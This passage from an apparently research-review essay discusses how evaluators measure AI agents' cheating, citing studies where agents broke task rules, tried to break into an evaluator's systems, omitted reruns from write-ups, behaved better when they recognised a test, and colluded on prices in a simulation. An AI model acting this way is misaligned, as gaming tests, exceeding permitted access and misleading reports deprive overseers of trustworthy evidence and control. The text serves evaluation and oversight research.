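An average cheating rate also doesn't show where the cheating happens. An agent that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4 per cent, as does an agent that cheats in 4 per cent of runs in every scenario. The first would be safe for most users but would cheat every time for those with that one task. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a pattern more like the first on another benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost no runs in most environments but in many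 runs in two of them, for an average of about 10 per cent. Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30 per cent of runs on that benchmark, although the two models have the same score in Gray Swan's test. As with economic games, a result from one set of situations may not apply to another.

It is harder to establish whether a model's behaviour on everyday tasks carries over to more serious conduct. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that it does. In support, InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. The study is evidence about the effects of learning to cheat, but it doesn't show that a model's score on everyday tasks predicts how it will behave when more is at stake. Showing that would require records of both kinds of conduct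 for many models.

### Asking a model whether it cheated

Britain's AI Security Institute compared records of what AI agents did with the agents' own later accounts. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covers tests of hacking skill in which an agent has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. Each task has rules about which systems the agent may attack and how. A judge model read the full record of every run and marked any attempt to break the rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that ran the test.

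All five models attempted to cheat in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). In one case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The agent tried to get into AISI's own systems by writing and running code on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert.

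When AISI asked the models about suspicious or prohibited actions, they did not reliably mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they named the action but called it allowed, which AISI thinks could be a genuine misunderstanding of the rules. The reasoning that models wrote out while they worked often didn't mention the cheating either. In some runs, the model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

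An admission is still much stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose an agent cheats in 10 per cent of runs, admits it in 45 per cent of those, and wrongly reports cheating in 2 per cent of its honest runs. Of 1,000 runs, 45 are cheating runs with an admission and 18 are honest runs with one, so an admission is correct 71 per cent of the time. Of the 937 denials, 55 come from cheating runs, so a denial lowers the probability of cheating only from 10 per cent to 6 per cent.

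### Research write-ups that left out the reruns

Agents usually end longer tasks with a report, and users often read only that. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that lets readers compare such reports closely with the record of the work. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a new method of training language models. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

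Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain by a generous count. The figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch AI accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training and excluded score improvements that fell outside the task.

Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. The models had rerun nearly identical experiments, which eventually produces a good score by chance. The best of five runs of a worthless method will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the true mean, and the best of 20 will be about 1.9 above. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's left them out. Both also described their methods as new and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on.

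Forgetting is a poor explanation for this, because the records show that both models had recognised, while working, that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 had written that they were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. They note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. The write-ups misled the reader mostly by omission, so checking each sentence against the facts would not have been enough.

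The same problem almost misled peralice. An automatic grader had correctly marked several runs by Fable 5.2 as cheating, based on the code. The runs looked honest, and the grader mistaken, because the model had described its solutions with numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did.

### Models that recognise a test

People may behave better than usual when they know a researcher is watching. Similarly, evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how the model behaves. Something like self-presentation can therefore affect a record of a model's actions, even when nobody has asked the model to describe itself.

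In one experiment, peralice added a line to the start of a task to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. This cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 per cent to 7 per cent, but that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 per cent to 53. The experiment took a few days and used one task with an obvious temptation to cheat, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If it held for other tasks, a test that Fable 5.2 could recognise as a test would miss about four fifths of its cheating.

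Less direct cues can also change a model's behaviour. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes evaluators who planted false labels in a task's files. GPT-5 refused more often when a label indicated a test of dangerous hacking skills, but it rarely mentioned the label in its final answer. Its written reasoning did seem to contain signs that it had noticed the test.

A model that recognises it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model ran a simulated business and sent rivals messages about fixing prices. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but did it anyway, and often justified its misconduct by saying that no real person would suffer. Recognising a test can therefore make scores too high or too low, and an evaluator can't correct them without knowing which.

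Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail and other crimes (safety report, quoted in Willison 2025). The model had often stated that the scenarios were tests, so the company did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic searched the model's internal activity for signs that it recognised a test, and found that in 43 per cent of test conversations these signs were connected to a choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company didn't report whether recognition made the model's conduct better or worse, or by how much.

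It is fair to object that a model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. This effect is easier to measure in models than in people. A person can't repeat an experiment without remembering the first time, but an evaluator can run a model hundreds of times on the same task, with and without a sign that it is a test, and compare how often the behaviour occurs.

### A procedure for evaluators

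Suppose a firm wants an AI agent to manage its shared file storage but worries about what the agent might delete. The evaluator should first define that behaviour precisely enough that two people reading the same log would agree on whether it happened. "Deletes or changes a file that another team is using, without permission" specifies an action and a target, as Ajzen and Fishbein recommended, while "acts responsibly" is too vague.

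She should then choose the record she can get that is closest to the conduct that concerns her. Logs of the agent doing this job in the firm would be best, but letting it work there could put real files at risk. The next best option is to test it in a copy of the firm's storage, with real file names and ordinary requests from staff. This is harder to recognise as a test than an invented company with one obvious temptation. Describing a situation and asking the agent what it would choose would be easier to run, but further from that conduct.

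*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known opportunities to cheat into programming tasks, so that a program can automatically detect whether an agent used one. This avoids relying on human readers or judge models, which can both be wrong. But the program detects only the shortcuts that the designer thought of, and an agent might recognise them as bait.

When sampling an agent's behaviour, using a variety of scenarios matters more than repeating the same ones. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs on average, but the rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The table shows how precisely different designs would estimate this average.

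| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 125 | 4.5 |
| 25 | 50 | 1,250 | 4.0 |
| 250 | 5 | 1,250 | 1.4 |

Running the same scenarios ten times as often barely reduces the error, while spreading that larger number of runs over new scenarios cuts it by more than two thirds. Ruling out rare misconduct also takes many runs. If 300 independent runs contain no case, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. The evaluator should repeat part of the sample with a sign that the scenario is a test, and report the rates with and without the sign.

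A judge model will probably have to read the logs, and she has to validate it against people. Suppose the judge catches 80 per cent of real cases and wrongly marks 3 per cent of clean runs. If it marks 6 per cent of all runs, the true rate is

(.06 − .03) / (.80 − .03) = .039

or about 4 per cent. For an agent that misbehaves in fewer than 1 per cent of runs, most of the marked cases would be false alarms. People should therefore check every marked run, as NIST, the American standards agency, did in its own review of cheating by agents. They should also read a random sample of unmarked runs, because checking the marked ones can't reveal what the judge missed.

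Rating broad qualities such as caution or helpfulness takes more human effort than counting deletions. Contreras had a median of 37 human ratings per model, which gave reliabilities of .62 for guardedness and .31 for verbosity. Reaching a reliability of .80 would take about 90 ratings per model for guardedness and 330 for verbosity, by the Spearman–Brown formula.

The evaluator should report the model's self-description separately from its behaviour instead of averaging the two into one score. The most useful figure is how often the agent disclosed misconduct recorded in the log. Suppose the agent deleted other teams' files in 3 per cent of runs and mentioned it in a third of those. A firm that gives the agent 50 jobs a week should then expect an unreported deletion in 2 per cent of them, or an average of one a week.
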